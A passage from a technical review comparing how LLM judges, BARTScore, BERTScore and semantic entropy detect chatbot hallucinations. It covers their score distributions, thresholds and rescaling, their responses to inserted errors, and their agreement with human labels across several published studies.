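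The same team also trained classifiers on both semantic entropy and token probabilities, which can still vary when all the answers agree. The combined classifiers had the best or tied-best AUROC in 11 of 26 comparisons across datasets and models, while scores based only on differences in meaning did so in one. But the classifiers need labelled hallucinations from the same kind of task, and they can still miss a wrong answer that a model repeats with high token probabilities.

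## How the four score distributions differ and how to compare them

The four scores differ in range, in where their values tend to fall, and in direction. High semantic entropy suggests a hallucination, while a low score usually does on the other three scales.

| Score | Possible values | Where values tend to fall |
|---|---|---|
| G-Eval | 1 to 5 or 0 to 1, depending on the software | on a few favoured grades, often high ones |
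| BARTScore | 0 and below, with no lower limit | published averages run from about −0.3 to −4.2 |
| Cosine similarity | −1 to 1 | in a narrow, high band that depends on the encoder |
| BERTScore | −1 to 1 | often between 0.85 and 0.95 |
| Semantic entropy, ten samples | 0 to 2.30 | often at exactly 0 when the model is sure |

### The shape of each distribution

Judge grades cluster near the top of the scale. In *Reference-Free Rating of LLM Responses via Latent Information*, Girrbach, Su and colleagues (2025) had 12 judge models grade a preferred and a rejected answer to each of 5,000 prompts. On a scale of 1 to 10, the preferred answers often scored above 8, and some judges gave even the rejected answers an average between 7 and 8.

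Many pairs tied as a result. On a scale of 1 to 5, Llama 70B graded the preferred answer higher in 50.1% of pairs and gave both answers the same grade in 42.5%. On a scale of 1 to 10, ties fell to 27.1%. These judges rated general quality without a reference answer, and a judge that checks facts against a reference may spread its grades more widely.

A model grading on a much finer scale may still give mostly the same few grades. In *Large Language Models are Inconsistent and Biased Evaluators* (2024), two older models, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, graded summaries from 1 to 100. Their 64,000 grades clustered at 90 and 95, with other peaks at round numbers such as 60, 70 and 80.

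G-Eval's probability weighting breaks many of these ties, but it discards the spread of the judge's distribution. A judge that is certain of a 3 and one split evenly between 1 and 5 both produce a score of 3. The spread also doesn't reliably predict human disagreement. In *Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution* (2025), the rank correlation between the two ranged from −0.01 to 0.36 for GPT-4o.

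Yes-or-no prompts, like the one for hallucinations in the original G-Eval paper, produce a different distribution. Girrbach and colleagues found that the probability of "yes" was mostly close to 0 or 1, and that it correlated less well with human and GPT-4 ratings than the weighted average did. But a wide gap between two clusters makes the exact threshold less important.

BARTScore has no floor because the logarithm of a probability falls without limit as the probability approaches zero. A token with a probability of one in a million contributes −13.8. A four-token answer scores −0.11 if every token has a probability of 0.9, but −3.53 if one token's probability is one in a million instead. Short answers can therefore produce a long tail of very low scores. *Learning to Substitute Words with Model-based Score Ranking* (2025) notes that there is no clear standard for a good BARTScore, and instead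 compares candidate texts with one another.

Cosine similarity and BERTScore have the opposite problem, because most of their values lie close together. BERTScore often falls between 0.85 and 0.95 when it uses the large version of the language model RoBERTa, according to *Rescaling BERTScore with Baselines*, a note that accompanies the software. The original paper, *BERTScore* (2019), suggests the geometry of the learned embeddings may be the cause.

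Semantic entropy can take only a limited number of values if the evaluator counts answers instead of using their probabilities. Ten answers can form 42 patterns of group sizes, from one group of ten to ten groups of one. In two pairs of patterns, both patterns have the same entropy, which leaves 40 possible values. The lowest is 0 and the next is 0.33, for a nine-to-one split, so every threshold between them produces the same labels.

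Many questions can tie at an entropy of 0, as Pawar and colleagues found. Using token probabilities adds values between the steps but doesn't separate these questions, because their answers all fall into a single group, which always has an entropy of 0.

### Why a fixed threshold fails

Valjakka and colleagues, at the University of Helsinki, searched for the thresholds that best matched human labels of factual correctness for answers by three models:

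| Score | Llama 3 8B | Gemma 2 9B | Mistral 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERTScore | 0.85 | 0.85 | 0.84 |
| BARTScore, reference to answer | −3.18 | −4.46 | −3.08 |
| BARTScore, answer to reference | −4.68 | −4.53 | −3.61 |
| ROUGE-L (word overlap) | 0.06 | 0.07 | 0.03 |

With these thresholds, an answer with a reference-to-answer BARTScore of −3.8 counts as correct if Gemma wrote it and as hallucinated if Llama or Mistral did. The gap between −4.46 and −3.08 corresponds to a fourfold difference in the typical probability of a token. It seems too large to be an accident of fitting, because when the researchers refitted the thresholds on two thirds of the answers at a time, Gemma's stayed between −4.46 and −4.25 and Mistral's between −3.32 and −3.05.

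Differences in length and style plausibly explain this, because introductory phrases and true additions can lower the score in this direction. If so, applying one threshold to all three models would partly separate them by how they write.

BERTScore's thresholds look far more stable partly because its scores fall in a narrow band. A difference of 0.01 is a tenth of the range from 0.85 to 0.95, and the search for the best threshold used steps of 0.01. Even at the same threshold of 0.85, BERTScore flagged 4.7 percentage points fewer of Llama's answers than the human annotator did, but 11.7 points more of Gemma's.

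The ROUGE-L thresholds are far below the 0.3 and 0.5 that other studies have used, and Valjakka and colleagues link the especially low value for Mistral to its longer answers. A correct full-sentence answer shares only a small proportion of its words with a very short reference, so a borrowed threshold of 0.3 would probably have flagged many correct answers in this sample. An evaluator therefore needs to fit the threshold on labelled answers from the chatbot in question and check it again when the chatbot or the type of question changes.

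### The 28-fold compression

Scores that crowd into a narrow band can also make chatbots look more alike than people find them. *Response drift across frontier large language models*, published in July 2026, reports an extreme case. Its 47 participants put 62 questions to ten chatbots and rated the answers from 1 to 5 for fidelity to a reference answer that experts had written. They did not know which chatbot had produced each answer. The study converted the 29,140 ratings into a deviation:

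deviation = (5 − rating) / 4

The average deviation was 47.0% for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and 80.4% for ChatGPT with GPT-5.2, a gap the study reports as 33.5 percentage points. The same two chatbots were only 1.2 points apart on an automatic similarity score, at 70.8% and 69.6%. Dividing 33.5 by 1.2 gives the 28-fold compression.

That figure applies to one pair of chatbots and one composite score, which combines embedding similarity with word overlap, parts of speech, sentiment and length. By embedding similarity alone, the two chatbots were 2.5 points apart, a 13-fold compression. Across all ten chatbots, average embedding similarity ranged from 0.753 to 0.833, about a quarter of the human range. The study did not test BERTScore, BARTScore, a judge model or semantic entropy.

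The automatic scores also failed to put the answers in the right order, which stretching the compressed similarity scale would not fix. Across the 620 combinations of chatbot and question, the composite had a correlation of 0.13 with human-rated deviation, so more similar answers tended to have slightly worse ratings. A linear regression on all seven automatic measures predicted the deviations less accurately than using the average deviation for every answer. Embedding similarity did better when averaged over all the questions, placing Claude and Gemini first and second, as people did.

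These results are weak evidence about hallucinations, because the participants rated how closely answers matched a single reference. A correct answer that took a different approach could get a low rating. Eight of the ten chatbots had deviations of 78–81%, equivalent to an average rating below 2. Factual errors alone don't seem enough to explain ratings that low.

### What rescaling changes

BERTScore's software can stretch the narrow band by subtracting a baseline:

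rescaled score = (score − b) / (1 − b)

Here b is the average BERTScore of a million pairs of random sentences. In an example from the *bert-score 0.3.13* documentation, rescaling changes an F1 of 0.959 to 0.759, which implies a baseline of about 0.83. With that baseline, scores from 0.85 to 0.95 become 0.11 to 0.70.

Stretching the scores makes them easier to read but keeps the answers in the same order, so rank correlation and AUROC, which depend only on order, don't change. The same is true of any transformation that preserves order, such as converting BARTScore's average log probability back into a probability. Semantic entropy needs its sign reversed first so that a higher value is better on every scale. Without this step, an AUROC of 0.8 would appear as 0.2.

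Linear rescaling, such as BERTScore's, does not change the Pearson correlation, but other transformations can. Suppose four answers have BARTScores of −1, −2, −3 and −12, and people rate them 4, 3, 2 and 1. The Spearman correlation is 1. The Pearson correlation is 0.87 for the raw scores and 0.94 after conversion to probabilities, because the very low score no longer dominates.

Averages of several scores are more fragile, since even straight-line rescaling can reverse the result:

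| Answer | G-Eval | BERTScore | Average | Rescaled BERTScore | Average after rescaling |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.60 | 0.95 | 0.78 | 0.70 | 0.65 |
| B | 0.80 | 0.85 | 0.83 | 0.11 | 0.46 |

Before rescaling, B has the higher average because the G-Eval scores are further apart and so affect the average more. After rescaling, A's average is much higher. The spread of each score acts as a hidden weight, even when the stated weights are equal. Putting every score on a scale from 0 to 1, as Bouchard and Chauhan do before taking a weighted average, doesn't remove this effect, because scores on the same scale can still have different spreads.

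Some rescaling methods also change the order of answers. The ratio in *Improving LLM-Powered EDA Assistants with RAFT* can do this because its numerator, the BARTScore of the reference given itself, varies from question to question. If the numerator were −0.5 for one question and −1.0 for another, answers scoring −2.0 and −3.0 would become 0.25 and 0.33, so the second would rank above the first. AUROC and rank correlation across questions could then change.

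An evaluator who has human ratings can adjust a judge model's grades to fit them. *From Rubrics to Reliable Scores* tested this kind of adjustment on four datasets with four judge models. In most cases, the adjusted scores matched the centre and spread of the human ratings better than grades taken directly from the rubric.

### Percentile ranks and p-values

A percentile rank replaces a score with its position in a comparison set. If 10% of the comparison answers have a BARTScore below −4 and 10% have a cosine similarity below 0.78, those two values have the same rank and can be compared directly. But ranks don't show how far apart the scores are, and a cut-off at the tenth percentile would flag a tenth of the comparison set whether or not those answers were wrong. In the Helsinki sample, 72% of the answers were hallucinated for HotpotQA, whose questions require several facts, and about 30%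 for each of the other two datasets.

A p-value avoids this problem by comparing a new case only with cases known to be correct. Li and colleagues use p-values in their 2025 multiple-testing method, which combines four scores computed from repeated answers to a question. One is semantic entropy, and another is a variant that groups the answers differently. The third measures graded similarity in meaning, and the fourth measures word overlap. The comparison set, called a calibration set, contains questions that the model reliably answers correctly. For each score, with higher values meaning more suspicious, the formula is:

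p = (1 + number of calibration questions that score at least as high) / (1 + number of calibration questions)

Suppose the calibration set has 999 questions and 19 of them score at least as high as the new question. Then p = (19 + 1)/(999 + 1) = 0.02, so a score this high is rare among questions that the model answers correctly. A question with a semantic entropy of 0 always has a p-value of 1, because every calibration question scores at least 0.

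The method sorts the four p-values from smallest to largest and flags the question if any of them falls below its own limit. These limits are stricter than 0.10 because each score adds another chance of a false alarm. For four scores and a target false-positive rate of 10%, they are about 0.012, 0.024, 0.036 and 0.048, leaving aside a small safety margin. If the sorted p-values are 0.020, 0.022, 0.15 and 0.40, the first is above its limit but the second is below, so the method flags the question based on two moderately unusual scores, neither of which would have been enough alone.

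Li and colleagues tested the method with four older models on TriviaQA and CoQA. The combination had the highest AUROC in six of the eight tests. At a false-positive rate of 10%, it caught the most hallucinations in only three, but it avoided the worst failures of the individual scores. With Llama 3.1 8B, the results were:

| Method | TriviaQA, hallucinations caught | CoQA, hallucinations caught |
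|---|---|---|
| Semantic entropy | 80.8% | 50.5% |
| Word overlap | 57.3% | 68.3% |
| Combination | 88.0% | 65.1% |

The tests also show that a good AUROC doesn't guarantee good results at a particular threshold. With Llama 2 13B on TriviaQA, semantic entropy had an AUROC of 0.93 and word overlap had 0.87. But at a false-positive rate of 10%, semantic entropy caught 80.8% of hallucinations and word overlap caught only 29.6%.

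In theory, the method keeps the false-positive rate below a chosen limit with high probability, provided the calibration set is large enough and new questions resemble the ones in it. The main tests used 1,000 calibration questions, too few for a strong guarantee, and the researchers adjusted the limits empirically to reach a 10% false-positive rate. They also labelled an answer correct if its ROUGE-L score exceeded 0.3, so the calibration set may have left out correct answers worded differently from the reference answer.

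All four scores measure disagreement among samples, so combining them would probably still miss an error that the model repeats every time. A score that checks the answer against a reference or source could catch some of those errors. The procedure would also work with G-Eval, BARTScore or cosine similarity if the evaluator first reversed their signs so that higher values were more suspicious.

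## How each score reacts when a known error is put into an answer

The four scales have no common unit, but an evaluator can compare how the scores react to the same change. The evaluator takes a correct text, inserts a controlled error such as a wrong date, and scores both versions with each method. Nobody has to label the results, because the inserted error makes the altered version worse.

The better tests include both errors, such as a wrong date, and harmless paraphrases, because a score that falls equally for both doesn't distinguish errors from harmless changes. Other tests insert more and more errors and check whether the score keeps falling.

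Several studies have applied more than one kind of score to the same altered texts. None included semantic entropy, and only the oldest included BARTScore.

### Early tests of BARTScore and BERTScore

He et al. damaged human-written news summaries in 18 ways. Some changes affected only grammar, while others negated sentences, swapped names or cut off the end. A score failed a test if its average did not keep falling as the damage increased.

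BARTScore and BERTScore passed most of these tests, including the ones with negated sentences and swapped names. The tests are easy to pass, since an average over 100 summaries can fall even if many individual scores rise. Passing them doesn't show that either score could identify a single false summary.

BERTScore and BARTScore both had trouble with summaries that had lost their endings. BERTScore's precision rose as more text was removed, which kept F1 from falling even though recall fell. He et al. suggest this happens because the opening parts of different summaries of an article resemble one another more than the later parts do. BARTScore's precision, F score and faithfulness versions also failed this test. This failure is less serious for a hallucination check, because a shortened answer leaves things out but adds nothing false.

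The researchers also had an algorithm search for small edits that would not lower the BERTScore. One edit changed "seven" coworkers to "eight" and raised the score by 0.28%. When they turned such edits into general rules, the rules did not have the same effect across the whole dataset, so the example shows that an error can go unpenalised but not how often this happens.

### Raising the share of false content

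In *On A Scale From 1 to 5*, Jing, Billa and Godbout (2024) tested judge models on summaries of customer-support conversations at the travel company Expedia. In each of 51 five-sentence summaries, they replaced one sentence at a time with an altered version, so the share of altered sentences rose from 0 to 100% in steps of 20 percentage points.

GPT-4o altered sentences in two ways. It either contradicted the source, for example by changing a charge of 1,078.84 Canadian dollars to 899.50, or kept the original sentence and added something the source did not mention, such as a comparison with the price of an iPhone.

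The judges graded faithfulness from 1 to 5 and explained their grades. The study also tested HHEM, a small detector trained on entailment data, and converted its output to the same scale:

| Judge or detector | No altered sentences | All contradict the source | All contain additions |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 4.90 | 1.06 | 1.29 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 4.92 | 1.12 | 1.27 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 4.35 | 1.00 | 1.55 |
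| HHEM | 4.25 | 1.55 | 3.27 |
| HHEM, fine-tuned on additions | 4.16 | 1.15 | 1.08 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 2.62 | 1.07 | 1.96 |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 5.00 | 4.65 | 4.35 |

All the average scores fell, but by very different amounts. Claude 3 Haiku gave high grades even when every sentence was wrong, and Llama 3.1 8B gave low grades to correct summaries. The untuned HHEM was much more sensitive to contradictions than to additions. The paper's stated baseline is a composite of ROUGE-L, BLEU (another measure of word overlap) and BERTScore, but its sensitivity comparison covers only the judges and detectors.

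GPT-4's average grade fell most after the first contradictory sentence, by 1.67 points, from 4.90 to 3.23. The second lowered it by another 0.97, and the last three together by 1.20. The first sentence with an addition lowered the average by only 0.77 points, partly because the rubric allowed a middle grade for unverifiable details that would not harm the reader's experience.

GPT-4 was more lenient when asked for a grade without an explanation. When every sentence contained an addition, its average grade was 2.16 without an explanation and 1.29 with one. This could matter for G-Eval, whose original form asks for the grade alone, although the study did not use G-Eval's probability weighting. These judges are all old now, so the exact grades are mainly of historical interest.

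*Can We Trust the Judges?* (Gharsallah, Robaldo and colleagues, 2026) compares judges with a method that checks one claim at a time. It uses 100 questions with paragraph-length reference answers and five versions of each answer, from a faithful paraphrase to one with most of its facts changed. In one example, the first altered version changes the date of the Declaration of Independence from 4 July 1776 to 5 August 1776, and the second changes it to 1781. The last version also has the colonies leaving Spanish rule.

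Six open-weight judges received the question, the reference and the answer, and gave whole-number grades from 1 to 5. The other method, from the evaluation package RAGAS, splits the answer and the reference into claims, checks whether each text supports the other's claims, and combines precision and recall. A perfect score would fall steadily with each level of damage and have a correlation of −1:

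| Method | Pearson correlation | Kendall's tau |
|---|---|---|
| Six judges | −0.62 to −0.74 | −0.70 to −0.86 |
| RAGAS with GPT-4o-mini | −0.87 | −0.95 |
| Claims split by Gemma 3 12B, checked by an entailment model | −0.82 | −0.96 |

RAGAS scores fell from 1 to about 0.2, which fits the design, since about a fifth of the facts stayed unchanged. Checking claims one at a time avoids much of the dilution that affects a single verdict on a whole paragraph. The judges' coarse grades may also have worsened their results, and G-Eval's weighting could separate some of the versions that received the same grade. The experiments date from 2025 and the largest judge had 70 billion parameters, so the results don't show that today's strongest judges would perform worse than RAGAS.

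The example also shows why the criterion matters. The question asks from whom the United States won independence, and the first three altered versions still correctly name Britain despite their false dates. A judge that checked only for the requested fact could reasonably pass them.

### Telling an error from a rewording

Dejl and Pearson (2026) made the most direct comparison of G-Eval with a similarity score in *EvalSense*, a software package developed at NHS England. They used language models to write clinical notes from 120 conversations between doctors and patients, then altered the notes at three levels. The first rephrased a note without changing its meaning. The second made small changes to test results, symptoms and treatment, and the third made changes large enough to affect the clinical interpretation.

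They then measured how well each score's ordering matched the three levels:

| Score | Average correlation with the levels |
|---|---|
| G-Eval, Gemma 3 27B as judge | 0.998–0.999 |
| G-Eval, Llama 3.1 8B as judge | 0.992–0.995 |
| G-Eval, Qwen3 14B as judge | 0.924–0.967 |
| BERTScore | 0.431 |
| ROUGE-1 (single-word overlap) | 0.323 |
| ROUGE-2 (word-pair overlap) | 0.049 |

The ranges cover both a brief and a detailed prompt. The choice of prompt made little difference except with Qwen3, which did better with the brief one. G-Eval did much better here than the judges in Gharsallah and colleagues' test, but the task was easier because there were only three levels and the changes within each level affected several parts of the note at once. The result is therefore not evidence that a small judge would notice one wrong year in a long answer.

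BERTScore probably did poorly because rephrasing a note also changes its tokens. *Beyond Fluency*, a 2026 study of spine-scan reports, measured the effects of errors and harmless rewrites separately. Paraphrasing a report and reversing a negation each lowered BERTScore by 6.6%. Moving a finding to the wrong part of the spine lowered it by 5.3%, while superficial changes to the report's structure lowered it by 11.5%. Any threshold strict enough to catch the misplaced finding would also reject many of the harmless rewrites.

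Comparing falls across different scales can mislead. *CTest-Metric* (2026) inserted errors into CT scan reports. At the most severe level, BERTScore fell by about 0.02, while GREEN, a score for radiology reports based on a language model, fell by 0.61. At two milder levels, GREEN fell by only 0.08 and 0.13. BERTScore's values usually lie in a narrow band, so a fall of 0.02 could still help detect errors if harmless edits barely moved the score, but the results from *Beyond Fluency* suggest that they do move it.

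*MedMeta* (2026) altered the evidence instead of the answer. Language models wrote conclusions from medical studies and from versions of those studies with the findings negated. In four of the six model set-ups, BERTScore was higher for the conclusions based on negated evidence. None of the differences exceeded 0.01.

Judges usually detect errors more readily, but they can also penalise harmless differences. *Do Automatic Factuality Metrics Measure Factuality?*, by Ramprasad and Wallace (2024), compared six scores on summaries that people had corrected and on summaries that GPT-4 had only reworded. Only the judge, GPT-4o-mini, consistently gave higher scores to corrected summaries and changed its scores fairly little for reworded ones. Most of the other scores also rose when the researchers added a random sentence from the source to a false summary without removing the error. The rise was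 often as large as after a real correction.

More recent judges do not always both catch errors and tolerate harmless changes. In *Beyond Scalar Scores* (2026), another radiology test, most language-model judges caught serious errors but also flagged harmless variation. Claude Sonnet 4.5 was the exception, with 91.5% for detecting serious errors and 84.0% for tolerating harmless differences. Most scores that did not use a language model stayed below 55% on both measures. In one set-up of *MAWILE* (2026), a newer judge, GPT-5.6 Luna, reacted as expected to only 62.9% of damaged items and changed its verdict after 6.0% of harmless edits.

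### Whether inserted errors predict human judgments

Language models wrote the errors in most of these tests, and those errors may differ from the ones chatbots make on their own. Gharsallah and colleagues had two evaluators compare the model-altered answers with versions altered by a human expert, without knowing which was which. They counted 82.5% of the 80 pairs as ties. That suggests the model-written errors were about as suitable as the expert's, but the expert's errors were also deliberate and may differ from those a chatbot makes by accident.

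In *LLM as a Meta-Judge*, Eigler, Libovický and Hurych (2026) tested whether a score that does well on inserted errors also agrees with people about real outputs. They had language models damage reference texts at six levels, from a paraphrase to severe hallucination. They then ranked versions of seven scores, including BERTScore but no LLM judge, by how closely each matched the level of damage, and compared that ranking with one based on human ratings of real system outputs.

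For questions in Czech and Slovak, the two rankings had a correlation of about 0.96 when Qwen3 30B inserted the errors. For news summaries, the correlation was 0.83 with Qwen3 but 0.04 with Llama 3.3 70B, even though both models received examples of each level of damage. Inserted errors can therefore be a good guide to which score to use for question answering, but an evaluator should confirm the choice on some of the chatbot's real answers.

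### The five Eiffel Tower answers

The table below gives the expected change in each of the four scores, relative to answer A in the running example. The entries are inferred from how the scores work, not taken from an experiment. They apply when the reference is "The tower opened in 1889", the judge sees this reference, and BARTScore measures the probability of the answer given the reference.

The notes in brackets show how much support the studies provide for each cell. "Tested" means a study made the same kind of change and used the same kind of score. "Similar test" means the change or the score was related but not the same. "No test" means the cell is based only on how the score works.

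| Answer | G-Eval | BARTScore | Cosine similarity | Semantic entropy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: "It opened in 1889" | starting point | starting point | starting point | starting point |
| B: "It opened in 1887" | large fall (tested) | clear fall (similar test) | very small fall (similar test) | none (by definition) |
| C: "It opened in 1889, two years after building began" | fall if the judge is strict (similar test) | fall (similar test) | moderate fall (similar test) | none (by definition) |
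| D: "It opened in 1889 and was designed by Haussmann" | fall (similar test) | fall, much as for C (no test) | moderate fall, much as for C (no test) | none (by definition) |
| E: "I am not sure" | fall if missing detail counts (similar test) | fall (no test) | largest fall (no test) | none (by definition) |

B contradicts the reference, so a competent judge should give it a low grade. Gharsallah and colleagues tested similar date changes, but in longer answers and together with other errors. BARTScore should also fall, because B has too few other words to offset the improbable year. It did fall on average when He and colleagues negated sentences or swapped names. Cosine similarity should hardly change, since only one digit differs. The encoder tests with a single altered fact suggest the same, but they did not test years separately.

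C is true, but the reference does not include when building began. A judge that penalises everything unsupported should mark it down, as GPT-4 did with additions in Jing and colleagues' test, but a judge that looks only for contradictions should not. The evidence for BARTScore is indirect. He and colleagues replaced summaries with the whole article, which was faithful to the source but contained much that the reference summaries left out, and BARTScore's precision fell from −2.72 to −3.02. *SMILE* (2025) describes a related case in which similarity scores were inaccurate for a long answer to a yes-or-no question because most of its text was unrelated to the reference "yes".

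Neither BARTScore nor cosine similarity can readily separate C from D with such a short reference. The judge might separate them if it has learned that Haussmann did not design the tower. Ramprasad and Wallace found signs that GPT-4o-mini uses such knowledge even when it should rely on the source. When the documents contained false claims, it preferred a true but unsupported summary to a supported one in 3.1% of cases. When the documents were accurate, it preferred a false, unsupported summary to a supported one in 0.2% of cases. Using outside knowledge is a fault in a faithfulness test, but it would help the judge detect the error in D.

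E makes no false claim, but its cosine similarity should be the lowest of the five because it shares neither subject nor wording with the reference. A judge might also mark E down for leaving out the date. In Jing and colleagues' study, GPT-4 gave the lowest grade to 6.8% of 1,393 correct sentences, mainly because the sentences were incomplete on their own.

Semantic entropy stays the same in every row, because editing one answer by hand does not change the samples. Only the version that Farquhar and colleagues used for biographies would react, since it compares the original claim with the new answers.

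## Judges, BARTScore and embedding scores against human labels on the same answers

Comparing how well different scores match human labels on a chatbot's own answers requires running them all on the same labelled answers. Tests with inserted errors measure only how a score changes in response to a known mistake.

Few studies compare more than two of the four scores with human labels on the same answers. *Evaluating Evaluation Metrics* (Kulkarni, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) compared a judge model and BERTScore with human labels. *A Human Assessment of Reference-Free and Reference-Based Evaluation Approaches* (Fani) did the same with G-Eval and BERTScore on a company's chatbot. Semantic entropy is studied in a largely separate literature. *BEACON* (2026) includes it alongside consistency checks that use scores such as BERTScore, and *The Illusion of Progress* (2025) tests it against labels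 from a judge model and from ROUGE.

| Pair of scores | Studies that ran both on the same texts |
|---|---|
| Judge model and BARTScore | the G-Eval paper and Lai and colleagues (summaries); Valjakka and colleagues (chatbot answers) |
| Judge model and cosine similarity or BERTScore | Kulkarni and colleagues, Valjakka and colleagues, Fani and Sinha (mainly answers and dialogue); Dejl and Pearson (altered clinical notes) |
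| BARTScore and BERTScore | Yuan and colleagues and He and colleagues (summaries); Valjakka and colleagues (chatbot answers) |
| Semantic entropy and judge model | *The Illusion of Progress*, where the judge supplies the labels |
| Semantic entropy and BERTScore | *BEACON* |
| Semantic entropy and BARTScore | none known |

None of these studies compares BARTScore with semantic entropy, although benchmarks of uncertainty methods on summaries may do so. For chatbot answers, Valjakka and colleagues come closest to covering all four scores, with judges, BARTScore and BERTScore tested on one labelled set. Most of these studies measure cosine similarity with BERTScore instead of comparing embeddings of whole texts, so there is less evidence about whole-text embeddings.

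### Early comparisons on summaries and dialogue

The first broad comparisons are now mainly of historical interest. TRUE, a 2022 benchmark by Honovich and colleagues, applied one protocol to factual-consistency datasets from several tasks so that researchers could compare scores example by example. Valjakka and colleagues cite it among the studies that found ROUGE-L and BERTScore of limited use for measuring faithfulness or factuality.

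The G-Eval paper tested its method on news summaries and conversations in 2023. On SummEval, G-Eval with GPT-4 matched human labels better than BARTScore and BERTScore did. BARTScore did better than G-Eval when Lai and colleagues later reran the comparison on factuality tests with the same judge model, so the ranking of the two depended on the dataset.

These results don't transfer easily to chatbot answers. A summary can be checked against a whole article, but a question-answering dataset often provides only a name or a date as the reference answer.

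### The 2025 comparison on dialogue and question answering

Kulkarni and colleagues used four datasets closer to chatbot use: Begin, FaithDial, HaluEval and TruthfulQA. Begin and FaithDial contain conversations in which the system must base its reply on a supplied passage. HaluEval contains answers and dialogue replies by ChatGPT. Only Begin and HaluEval came with hallucination labels, so the comparison with human labels is limited to those two. For FaithDial and TruthfulQA, the researchers generated new answers with 37 models ranging from 125 million to 70 billion parameters.

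The embedding score in the comparison is BERTScore between the reply and the supplied passage. The judge, GPT-4, gave a yes-or-no verdict on each reply. The two kinds of output required different measures of agreement:

- For yes-or-no verdicts, the study used weighted F1. F1 combines the share of flagged answers that really are hallucinated with the share of hallucinations caught. The weighted version computes F1 for each of the two labels and averages them according to how common each label is.
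- For continuous scores, it used PR-AUC, the area under the precision-recall curve, which summarises the same two shares over all possible thresholds.

Guessing would give about 0.50 on PR-AUC and 0.50–0.56 on weighted F1.

| Labelled set | GPT-4 judge (weighted F1) | BERTScore with the passage (PR-AUC) | Combined score (PR-AUC) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Begin CMU | 0.84 | 0.70 | 0.65 |
| Begin TC | 0.71 | 0.67 | 0.65 |
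| Begin WoW | 0.77 | 0.43 | 0.96 |
| HaluEval dialogue | 0.74 | 0.61 | 0.42 |
| HaluEval question answering | 0.66 | 0.83 | 0.93 |
| Average | 0.74 | 0.65 | 0.72 |

The averages of 0.74 and 0.65 do not show how much better the judge was, because the measures differ. It is safer to compare each method with guessing. The judge did better than guessing on all five sets, while BERTScore did worse than guessing on one.

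BERTScore did best on HaluEval's question answering, but Sinha's embedding detector flagged every faithful answer on the same kind of material. The two results are compatible because Sinha used a different kind of embedding score and set the threshold to catch about 95% of hallucinations, which is a much harder test than an average over all thresholds.

The scores also agreed poorly with one another. BERTScore had a mild positive correlation with Q², which generates questions from the reply and checks their answers against the passage. Most other correlations were weak. On Begin, a trained consistency evaluator from the UniEval suite had a moderate negative correlation with GPT-4's ratings.

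Agreement on labels could be misleading too. On Begin CMU and Begin TC, the sets of replies that BERTScore and the consistency evaluator labelled correctly overlapped by more than 80%, because both scores labelled every reply as hallucinated. If 85 of 100 replies are hallucinations, a score that flags all 100 is right 85 times, and it shares most of those 85 correct labels with any accurate judge. Kulkarni and colleagues call this a mirage of success. Cohen's kappa corrects for this, because a score that always gives the same label has a kappa of 0.

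The scores also disagree about refusals. Early Gemma models often declined to answer, and their replies had a low BERTScore because a refusal has little in common with the passage. GPT-4 and a classifier trained on dialogue rated these replies better. An evaluator comparing a chatbot that often refuses with one that rarely does could therefore reverse the ranking by switching scores.

The choice of score also affected conclusions about model size. On TruthfulQA, GPT-4's verdicts varied significantly with size, but BERTScore with the reference material did not (p = 0.12).

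The combined score merged five scores, including BERTScore and GPT-4's verdict, using factor analysis, a statistical method that looks for common patterns in several measurements. It did very well on two datasets, but on HaluEval dialogue it did worse than guessing and worse than BERTScore alone. Combining scores can therefore make results worse when some of the scores are unreliable for the task.

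### Nine hundred labelled answers

Valjakka and colleagues ran the most informative comparison for short factual questions. They had Llama 3 8B, Gemma 2 9B and Mistral 7B answer the same questions, about 100 each from TriviaQA, HotpotQA and TruthfulQA, which produced 900 answers.

One annotator labelled every answer for factual correctness, checking each specific claim against the reference answer and then, if that did not settle the matter, against public sources such as Wikipedia. The annotator found hallucinations in 401 answers and none in the other 499. A second annotator labelled a third of the answers and agreed with the first at a kappa of 0.81, which gives a rough idea of how much agreement an automatic score could reach.

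Seven judge models then labelled the same answers for faithfulness to the reference with one prompt and for factual correctness with another, following the rules already applied to the Eiffel Tower answers. The faithfulness prompt also included an instruction not to use outside knowledge. A longer version of the factual-correctness prompt did not consistently improve the results.

The table shows each judge's kappa with the first annotator, averaged over the three models that wrote the answers:

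| Judge | Faithfulness prompt | Factual-correctness prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 0.72 | 0.74 |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.19 | 0.72 |
| GPT-5-mini | 0.41 | 0.72 |
| GPT-5-nano | 0.51 | 0.65 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 0.47 | 0.57 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 0.30 | 0.51 |
| Llama 3 8B | 0.29 | 0.33 |

The researchers tuned the similarity scores' thresholds in two ways, once on all the answers being tested and once on two thirds of them, with the remaining third held back for the test. The first method is optimistic, because the threshold has already been fitted to the right labels. These are the average kappas:

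| Score | Tuned on the test answers | Tuned on other answers |
|---|---|---|
| ROUGE-L (word overlap) | 0.43 | 0.40 |
| BERTScore | 0.43 | 0.40 |
| BARTScore, probability of the reference given the answer | 0.41 | 0.38 |
| BARTScore, probability of the answer given the reference | 0.34 | 0.29 |

With the right prompt, the four judges accessed through OpenAI and Anthropic agreed with the annotator far better than any similarity score. Claude Opus 4.7 gave the same label as the annotator for about 88% of the answers, compared with 72% for BERTScore with its optimistic threshold. Labelling every answer as free of hallucinations would have matched the annotator's label for 55%.

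BERTScore's embeddings did no better than counting shared words. This fits the encoder tests, in which a wrong name or number often changed the score less than rewording did.

Three features of the design favour the judges. A judge can use knowledge from its training to reject a false detail that the reference doesn't mention, while BERTScore and BARTScore can only compare the answer with the reference. The factual-correctness prompt also closely follows the annotators' own rules, so some of the agreement between judges and annotators comes from using the same definition. Finally, BARTScore used the model fine-tuned on news summaries and might have done somewhat better with the paraphrase version.

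The study also doesn't test BARTScore's faithfulness version, because none of the answers had a source document.

### What changing the prompt did

GPT-5.4's results depended heavily on the prompt. With the faithfulness prompt, its kappa ranged from 0.02 for Mistral's answers to 0.31 for Llama's, below ROUGE-L's. With the factual-correctness prompt, it ranged from 0.62 to 0.78. Claude Opus 4.7's kappa changed little, from 0.69–0.74 with the first prompt to 0.71–0.76 with the second.

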